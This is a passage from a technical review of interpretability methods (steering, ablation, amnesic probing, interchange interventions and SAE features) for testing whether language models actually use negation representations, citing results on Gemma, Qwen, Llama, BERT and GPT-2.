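Swapping a feature's natural values between inputs is a stricter test than steering. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, studied a published feature in Gemma 2 2B that distinguishes unknown people, films and places from known ones. Steering with it strongly increases how often the model declines to answer. But giving it the value it takes on a matched question about an unknown entity transferred only a small fraction of the normal difference in behaviour. The feature had a large effect only when Che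 and Li pushed it beyond its natural range, so it explains little of the model's ordinary behaviour even though it predicts and steers well.

Researchers should swap the features as a group as well as one at a time. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found three features in a small Qwen model that could stand in for one another. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and car-repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three could fill the text with placeholders. By a strict count, this damage appeared in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they pushed the activations equally far in random directions. If several negation features are interchangeable in this way, testing them one at a time would make each look unused.

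Exchanging the whole activation at the same words would show how large the effect could be. The results could then point to different explanations:

| Probe's top features | Features with the largest estimated effect | Whole activation | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large effect | Large effect | Large effect | The model reads the features that the probe weights most |
| Small effect | Large effect | Large effect | The model reads negation from other features |
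| Small effect | Small effect | Large effect | The signal is in the SAE's error term or spread over many features |
| Small effect | Small effect | Small effect | The answer doesn't depend on these words at this layer |

Only the first result would support step 4. It would be more convincing if it held for probes with different penalties, and for sentences with "never" and "no" as well as "not", since absorption could change which feature represents negation in those sentences.

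In the closest existing study, Nguyen and colleagues found that one SAE feature per model is enough to add or remove negation in a translation. They selected features by difference in means, which excludes suppressors like B, and did not compare the selected features with those a trained probe would weight most. Their result shows that a feature that predicts negation well can also control it, at least when a researcher sets the feature's strength.

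## Tests that remove, add or exchange negation features

Three interventions can test whether later layers use a feature: removing it (ablation), setting its strength by hand (as in steering), and exchanging it (an interchange intervention). In the formulas below, $h$ is the activation, $z_f(x)$ is the feature's value on input $x$, and $d_f$ is its decoder direction.

| Intervention | New activation | What a change in the output can establish |
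|---|---|---|
| Removal | $h' = h - z_f(x)\,d_f$ | The output depends on what the feature normally contributes |
| Addition | $h' = h + \alpha\,d_f$ | The feature's direction is able to change the output |
| Exchange | $h' = h + \big(z_f(x') - z_f(x)\big)\,d_f$ | The feature's normal difference between two inputs causes part of the difference in output |

For the sentence "The room is not ready", removing the negation feature should change the answer to "Is the room ready?" from "no" to "yes". For "The room is ready", removing it should change nothing because the feature is already at zero.

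### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed a removal test that targets a whole property rather than a single feature. They train a linear classifier to detect the property, delete the direction it relies on, and train another classifier on what remains. For a yes-or-no property and a classifier with a weight vector $w$ of length one, each round computes

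$$h' = h - (w^\top h)\,w.$$

Researchers stop the deletion procedure, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), when a new classifier does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. They then pass the cleaned activation to the rest of the model and measure how its output changes.

Deleting many directions could harm a model regardless of what information they hold. As a control, Elazar and colleagues deleted the same number of random directions from BERT's final activations and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. The input included that word, so BERT's accuracy before any deletion was about 94 percent.

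| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion (%) | Word accuracy after random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
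| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe on BERT's activations could find the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 59, but deleting this information didn't hurt word prediction at all. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much the deletion hurt word prediction. Deleting information about grammatical relations did hurt it, but this removed 738 of the activations' 768 dimensions, and a control that deleted the same number of random dimensions did most of the same damage.

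The result for phrase boundaries depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, BERT had to predict it from context and was normally right 57.7 percent of the time. Deleting information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for deleting random directions. Deleting information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions. BERT therefore seems to make slight use of phrase boundaries when it can't copy the word.

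A second control tests whether the deletion also removed other information. Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its word-prediction step. Accuracy recovered to 97.3 percent for broad parts of speech but only to 73.8 percent for grammatical relations, so deleting grammatical relations must have removed more than the labels. The test is somewhat lenient, because adding labels and retraining also raised the unaltered model's accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

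To apply the method to negation, a researcher would delete everything a linear probe can detect about negation at one layer and check whether the model still answers questions about negated sentences correctly. The choice of layer matters because the model could have finished using "not" before that layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may similarly process phrase boundaries before its final layer, in which case their test on the final layer would miss it.

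### A removal effect that changed sign

A drop in performance is informative only if the score measures performance correctly. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, removed attention heads, rather than SAE features, and measured the effect with a "Negation Effect Score":

$$\mathrm{NES} = \log P(t \mid a) - \log P(t \mid n),$$

where $a$ is the beginning of an affirmative sentence, $n$ the same beginning with a negation, and $t$ one target word that could follow either.

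The paper counts a positive score as a failure, but a positive score is the correct result if $t$ is the word that completes the affirmative sentence. For example, a model that handles negation should make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is not" than after "The capital of France is". The paper reports a failure rate of 100 percent on sentences about capitals, with an average score of 2.04. If the targets are the actual capitals, GPT-2 responded in the right direction every time, and "not" typically made the capital about 7.7 times less likely.

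Al Mofael and colleagues looked for attention heads that matter for negation by replacing each head's output on a negated sentence with its output on the affirmative version. The most influential heads were in layers 4 to 6. On 402 sentence pairs about abilities, setting these heads' outputs to zero for the negated sentence raised the score for all five forms of negation. But on xNot360, an outside set of 360 pairs, removing eight heads lowered the average score from 0.762 to 0.755.

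The intervention changed only the negated run, so a higher score means that the target became less likely after the negation. On the usual reading of such a score, removing the heads made GPT-2 more sensitive to negation on the paper's own sentences and very slightly less sensitive on xNot360, where the change was equivalent to a 0.7 percent change in the target's probability. The paper's discussion partly supports this reading, as it suggests that the heads favour affirmative statements in the artificial sentences, so removing them could help the model respond correctly to the negation.

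Inserting outputs from the affirmative sentence should make the two runs more alike and bring the score closer to zero, but it raised the score further, which is also hard to reconcile with a circuit for negation. The heads do influence what GPT-2 predicts after a negation, and removing random heads had little effect. But if either a rise or a fall can count as support, the experiment doesn't test whether the heads represent negation. A researcher needs to state in advance which answer should become more likely.

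### Adding a negation feature during translation

Nguyen and colleagues provide the best evidence that a feature predicting negation can also control it. They asked models to translate a sentence and added or subtracted a multiple of a direction at every token of that sentence, but not at the tokens of the instruction or the generated text.

They first used a dense direction, the average difference between activations at words like "happy" in negated and affirmative sentences. This direction worked best in a limited range of early and middle layers. Probes stayed accurate over a much wider range, so a layer with a perfect probe can be a poor place to control negation.

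Nguyen and colleagues then looked for single SAE features with the same effect. At each layer, they ranked features by difference in means and steered with the top ten together. Only three layers in Gemma-3-4B, five in Qwen3.5-9B and two in Llama-3.1-8B gave good results. In those layers, they steered with each of the ten features alone, testing 30, 50 and 20 features in the three models respectively. These features had all ranked highly for their association with negation, but only a small fraction strongly controlled it. They kept the most effective feature in each model and tested it on 100 new sentence pairs per language.

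A translation counted as a success only if it had the opposite polarity, was in the right language and wasn't repetitive. It also had to resemble the model's normal translation of the opposite sentence, so a negated sentence about something else would fail. For Gemma-3-4B, human judges agreed with this automatic scoring 96.5 percent of the time. The table shows the success rates for adding and for removing negation, by the language of the original sentence.

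| Model and layer of the feature | Change | English | Vietnamese | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 4 | Adding negation | 96.0 | 91.0 | 97.0 | 95.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 4 | Removing negation | 91.0 | 95.9 | 95.0 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, layer 10 | Adding negation | 97.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, layer 10 | Removing negation | 95.0 | 93.9 | 97.0 | 97.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 13 | Adding negation | 83.8 | 72.0 | 87.0 | 90.0 |
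| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 13 | Removing negation | 91.0 | 57.1 | 92.0 | 82.3 |

Random directions of the same length as the dense ones had almost no effect. In every model and language, the typical success rate was zero for adding negation and at most 8 percent for removing it. The difference makes sense because a disturbance can make a model drop a "not" but is unlikely to make it insert one in the right place. Successful additions are therefore stronger evidence than successful removals.

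The features also worked in languages that were not used to choose them. For translations from Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian into English, success rates were at least 86.9 percent in Gemma and Qwen and 77.2 percent in Llama. On 216 longer sentences adapted from FLORES-200, a standard translation test, removal succeeded at least 91.6 percent of the time. Addition succeeded more than 90 percent of the time in Gemma and Qwen, but only 62.9 percent for Chinese sentences in Llama. The true rates for these longer sentences may be slightly lower, because a language model judged the translations and its judgments were more lenient than those of the human judges.

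### Three firing patterns

The three features have similar effects on translations, although the Gemma feature normally fires on the negation cue, the Llama feature on other words in the negated context, and the Qwen feature on both. In French, the Gemma feature fires on both parts of "ne … pas".

None of the three features detects negation perfectly in every language. In the Vietnamese examples, the Gemma feature fires on the word for "I" equally often in negated and affirmative sentences. In Chinese, it fires 41 times on the word for "very" in affirmative sentences, where that word takes the place of the negation cue. The Llama feature rarely fires on Vietnamese sentences, and its control is weakest there. The Llama SAE may have captured negation less well in Vietnamese than in the other languages.

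The different patterns could reflect different stages of processing. The Gemma feature comes from an early layer, where attention may not yet have moved much information away from "not". This would fit *How Language Models Compute Negation*, which finds that models first merge negation into nearby information and later pass it on. The steering experiment can't confirm this order, because it adds the same direction to every word of the sentence. It could work whether the model normally uses the feature at "not", at "happy" or nowhere.

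### Steering strength and the limits of translation

Nguyen and colleagues changed the models' activations much more than negation normally does. A multiple of 1 would reproduce the average natural difference between negated and affirmative sentences, but the smallest they tried was 2, and they set the length of the SAE interventions to match a multiple of 4. In Gemma-3-4B, at the layer of the chosen feature, steering along the dense direction added negation in 9.2 percent of cases at a multiple of 2, 96.9 percent at 4 and 67.3 percent at 6. Success depended much less on strength in Qwen, where it was already 95.0 percent at a multiple of 2. They also intervened on every word in the sentence, whereas the Gemma feature normally fires on only one or two.

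The natural size is hard to define for Gemma. At another layer, a single dimension accounts for 85.5 to 92.6 percent of the dense direction's squared length but has almost no effect on polarity. Two vectors of equal length can therefore differ greatly in the part that influences the translation.

Successful steering in translation, even at a natural strength, would not settle step 5. Translation requires carrying negation from one language to another, but not drawing conclusions from it. A model could treat "not" much as it treats "often", as something to express in the new sentence, without inferring that a man who is "not happy" might complain.

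Some examples do show an effect on meaning beyond the word "not". The models had translated 44 negated Chinese sentences with expressions such as "unwilling" or "rarely". Subtracting the dense direction reversed the meaning of 30 of these translations, for instance from "unwilling to participate" to "want to participate". But the Chinese sentences contained an explicit negation cue, so suppressing that cue before the model chose an English word would produce the same result.

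The experiments also don't test whether the features identify the scope of negation. The short sentences have only one clause. In the longer ones, Nguyen and colleagues marked the main clause and intervened only there, so they supplied the scope themselves. The results are good evidence for a qualified version of step 4, that later layers respond to the directions of these features when producing a translation. They don't show how much the features contribute at their normal values or whether the model uses them to answer questions.

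*Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, an ICLR 2026 workshop study, comes closer to testing logic. It tests Gemma-2-27B with invented words, so the model can't answer from knowledge about real things. The study identifies a small set of SAE features at layer 10 that respond to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-", and reports that intervening on them inverts the model's logical state. These include forms of negation that Nguyen and colleagues left out. A feature that fires on all four could still be a detector of negative words, though. Sentences such as "There is no doubt that the wug is blue", which contains "no" but affirms that the wug is blue, would help to test this. The study also finds that ablating features in early layers reduces later representations by about 40 percent. This links the layers to one another, but linking them to the model's answers requires measuring those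 answers too.

### Exchanging values between examples

An interchange intervention uses a value that the model produced on another input, so the experimenter does not have to choose a steering strength. It can also test composition, because the correct result depends on both the swapped value and the unchanged part of the sentence.

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) uses pairs of sentences that differ in one noun. If children are holding flowers, they are holding plants, because "plants" is the broader word. Negation reverses the inference, so if the children are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers. The model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first ("entailment") or not ("neutral"). Of the dataset's 2,678 examples, 1,202 contain "not".

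A version of BERT trained on a standard inference dataset correctly answered 94.4 percent of the examples without "not", but only 2.2 percent of those with it. It answered as if "not" were absent. After further training on negated examples, it correctly answered 90.0 percent of negated examples with new nouns.

Geiger and colleagues then asked whether the retrained model follows a simple procedure. Let $r$ be $+1$ if the noun in the first sentence is narrower than the one in the second, and $-1$ if it is broader. Let $n$ be 1 if the sentences contain "not" and 0 otherwise. The procedure computes

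$$\text{answer} = (1 - 2n)\,r,$$

where $+1$ stands for "entailment" and $-1$ for "neutral".

Probes could read $r$ from 34 of the 36 places that Geiger and colleagues examined, so probing couldn't show which of them the model relies on. They therefore exchanged vectors. If a place $L$ holds the relation between the nouns, and the model uses it as in the procedure, then running example $i$ with the vector from example $j$ at $L$ should give

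$$\mathrm{BERT}_{L(i)\to L(j)}(i) = (1 - 2n_i)\,r_j.$$

Suppose example $i$ has the premise "The children are not holding plants" and the hypothesis "The children are not holding flowers". The noun becomes narrower, and because of "not", the correct answer is "entailment". The table shows the expected effects of two exchanges whose source examples are made up and contain no negation.

| Source of the new vector | Relation between its nouns | Correct answer for the source | Predicted answer for $i$ after the exchange |
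|---|---|---|---|
| "He has a pug" to "He has a dog" | Narrower to broader | Entailment | Neutral |
| "He sat under a tree" to "He sat under an elm" | Broader to narrower | Neutral | Entailment |

The vector from the pug example should reverse the answer, because the relation has changed and "not" still applies. The vector from the tree example should leave the answer unchanged, because it holds the same relation. The predicted answer in both cases is the opposite of the correct answer for the source, so a vector that carried only the source's final answer would give the wrong result each time.

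Geiger and colleagues chose the third layer's vector for the changed noun in the second sentence and ran about 7 million exchanges, one for every pair of examples. They found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples within which every exchange gave the predicted answer. If exchanges had random effects, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 examples would be below $10^{-8}$. Many of the exchanges changed the model's answer, so the results didn't match the predictions simply because the vector had no effect.

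For these examples, the model combined the relation between the nouns with negation as step 5 requires. However, the largest group covers only 3.7 percent of the dataset and 13 of the dataset's 69 narrower nouns. Geiger and colleagues searched only part of the possibilities, so larger groups may exist. They also exchanged the relation between the nouns and left negation in place, so the experiment shows that the model reverses the relation, but not where the signal that causes the reversal is located.

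The same design could test an SAE feature for negation. The model would read "The door is indeed locked" and answer the question "Is the door locked?" If the feature represents negation, giving it the value it has at "not" in "The train is not late" should change the answer from "yes" to "no". Giving it the value it has at "indeed" in "The train is indeed early" should leave the answer unchanged, even though the correct answer to "Is the train late?" would also be "no" for that sentence. If this second exchange also changed the answer to "no", the feature would represent an answer rather than negation.

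### Incomplete and unselective interventions

An intervention can leave some information about negation in place, which the model may still use to answer correctly. It can also alter tense or sentiment, so a changed answer may have nothing to do with negation.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both problems with separate probes that check the altered activation. Completeness is high when the probe for the target property gives the result the researcher intended. Selectivity, which here has a different meaning from Hewitt and Liang's, is high when probes for other properties give the same result as before:

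$$C = 1 - \delta(\hat P, P^*), \qquad S = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat P_{\text{other}}, P_{\text{other}})}{m}, \qquad R = \frac{2CS}{C+S}.$$

Here $\hat P$ is a probe's distribution after the intervention, $P^*$ is the intended distribution, and $P_{\text{other}}$ is the original distribution for another property. The distance $\delta$ is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and $m$ is the largest possible value of $\delta$. The formula for $C$ applies to switching a property. For removal, the distance needs rescaling. $R$ is the overall reliability.

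Suppose a researcher tries to switch a sentence from negated to affirmative, and the probe gives "affirmative" a probability of 0.9. Completeness is then 0.9. If a probe for the past tense falls from 0.95 to 0.76, the distance is 0.19 out of a maximum of 0.95, so selectivity is 0.8. Reliability is about 0.85.

Canby and colleagues tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". They tried to change the subject's number without changing that of the other noun. The table shows results for the final layer.

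| Method | Intended effect | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switch the property, using linear classifiers | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switch the property, using a nonlinear classifier | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Remove the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Remove the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Amnesic probing uses INLP, whose low completeness weakens any conclusion that a model doesn't use a property, because other parts of the model might still have access to that property. AlterRep uses the same linear classifiers as INLP but moves the activation to the other side of their decision boundaries, which nearly doubles reliability compared with INLP.

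Canby and colleagues suggest that removal may score poorly partly because the checking probes were never trained on activations for a subject without number. Every subject in these English sentences is singular or plural, so no real sentence corresponds to such an activation. A method that tried to make a sentence neither negated nor affirmative would have the same problem.

Removing an SAE feature by setting it to zero is less of a problem if the feature fires only under negation, because zero is its normal value in affirmative sentences. Whether this removes all the information about negation then depends mainly on whether other features or the SAE's error term also hold some. A probe on the altered activation can check this.

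Newer methods may reduce the trade-off between completeness and selectivity. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the small model Pythia-70M. The paper's method for switching a property reached perfect completeness and was more reliable than three earlier methods on most of the grammatical tests.

Steering with a feature that predicts only negation may still change other properties of the output. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known values for tense, sentiment, topic and active or passive voice. Most SAE features predicted only one of these properties, but steering with the best feature for one property often changed several others. Steering with a negation feature could similarly make a sentence more negative in tone. Nguyen and colleagues partly guarded against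 such side effects by comparing each steered translation with the normal translation of the opposite sentence, but their threshold was a character-overlap score of 30 out of 100, which allows considerable differences.

### Backup components and reconstruction error

Removing a feature may have no effect even if the model normally uses it, because later parts of the model can compensate. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite McGrath and colleagues, who found normally inactive components that take over when a researcher ablates another component. If such a backup restored the correct answer about the room, removing the negation feature would make it look unused.

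A researcher can look for backups by ablating suspected components together, or by holding later components at their values from the normal run so that they can't respond to the ablation. If the answer now changes, the feature contributes to it and the backup was hiding the effect.

The SAE's reconstruction error can make a feature's effect look larger or smaller than it is. If a researcher replaces the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction and then removes a feature, the model also loses everything in the error term, and that loss, rather than the feature's removal, may change the answer. Subtracting only $z_f d_f$ from the original activation avoids this because it leaves the error in place. But any information about negation in the error also stays, and the model may still use it.

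Nguyen and colleagues derive how much of the dense direction the SAE leaves out. If $\varepsilon$ is the error and a bar denotes an average over sentences, the direction built from all SAE features is

$$d_{\text{SAE}} = d_{\text{dense}} - \big(\bar\varepsilon_{\text{neg}} - \bar\varepsilon_{\text{aff}}\big).$$

The two directions are the same if the average error doesn't change with negation. The steering results suggest that the missing part matters little for translation. At the layers of the chosen features, the dense direction added negation in 96.9 percent of English sentences in Gemma, 97.0 percent in Qwen and 89.8 percent in Llama. It removed negation in 86.0, 95.0 and 84.0 percent, respectively. These rates are close to those of the single features, though they come from a different set of sentences. The error could still contain a second copy of the information, which would matter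 for removal even though steering works without it.

### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also produce the expected output through a part of the model that normally plays no role. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The third unit does all the work. The output ignores the first unit, and the second would affect the output but is always zero.

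Let $x = 1$ stand for a negated sentence and $x = 0$ for an affirmative one. A researcher runs the network on the affirmative input and replaces the activation's component along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ with its value on the negated input. The hidden units become $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0)$, and the output is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, as if the sentence were negated. The difference between the inputs comes from a unit that the rest of the network does not use, and the effect comes from a unit that never normally changes, so the result is misleading evidence that the direction carries negation.

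They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model reads a sentence that mentions Mary and John together and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", so the right continuation is "Mary". They searched one MLP for a direction that would make the model choose the other name. Exchanging the value along this direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent, but exchanging the whole MLP activation didn't reduce it at all. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output ignores, the reduction fell to 13.5 percent.

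A direction in the residual stream passed the same kind of check. Its effect was 140.7 percent before the correction, enough to reverse the average preference, and 127.5 percent after it. Makelov and colleagues conclude that interventions on the residual stream are less prone to the illusion. This is reassuring for the features Nguyen and colleagues studied, which are all in the residual stream.

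Steering has a simpler version of the problem, since adding to the second unit alone would change the toy network's output. The translation features respond to negation, so they are not dormant like that unit. But the SAE's encoder determines when a feature fires, while steering uses the feature's decoder direction. The two could involve different parts of the activation, as with the first two units of the toy network.

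Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even good, intuitive explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions reported in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in the toy network are somewhat arbitrary, because rotating its hidden units can turn the "illusory" direction into the one that carries the signal. They consider the distinction meaningful in a real transformer because such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

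A researcher can check whether the altered activation resembles any that the model normally produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that exchanges along a mean difference, SAE interventions and learned directions all moved activations away from their natural distribution, even when the model then behaved as intended. Giving one feature a natural value therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole activation is natural. A result is more convincing if it also holds for exchanges that keep the altered activations close to those from real sentences.

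### Maps flexible enough to fit any model

Interchange interventions often involve a learned map that converts activations into new coordinates, one of which is supposed to hold the variable of interest. The researcher exchanges that coordinate and converts the result back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{exchange}(\phi(h), \phi(h'_{\text{source}}))\big).$$

If the map $\phi$ is flexible enough, it can create the expected result by itself. To do this, it must detect what each input contains and return an activation that makes the model produce the desired output.

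In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any procedure for a task. They also trained such maps on language models with random weights, using the task with Mary and John. The models couldn't do the task, but the exchanges still gave the predicted result 100 percent of the time. A perfect score in an interchange experiment therefore proves nothing about a model if the researcher doesn't limit the map.

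A linear map avoids this form of the problem. But Sutter and colleagues point out that requiring a linear map assumes that the model stores information linearly, which may be false. Canby and colleagues' results give some reason for concern, because nonlinear interventions were more reliable than linear ones in BERT's first nine layers.

Exchanging a single SAE feature allows much less of this kind of fitting, because the feature's encoder and decoder are fixed before the experiment and were trained without the model's answers about negation. The exchange also changes the activation along only one direction. Searching thousands of features for the one with the best effect allows some fitting again, so the chosen feature has to work on new sentences. Repeating the search on a model with random weights would show how much of the success comes from the search.
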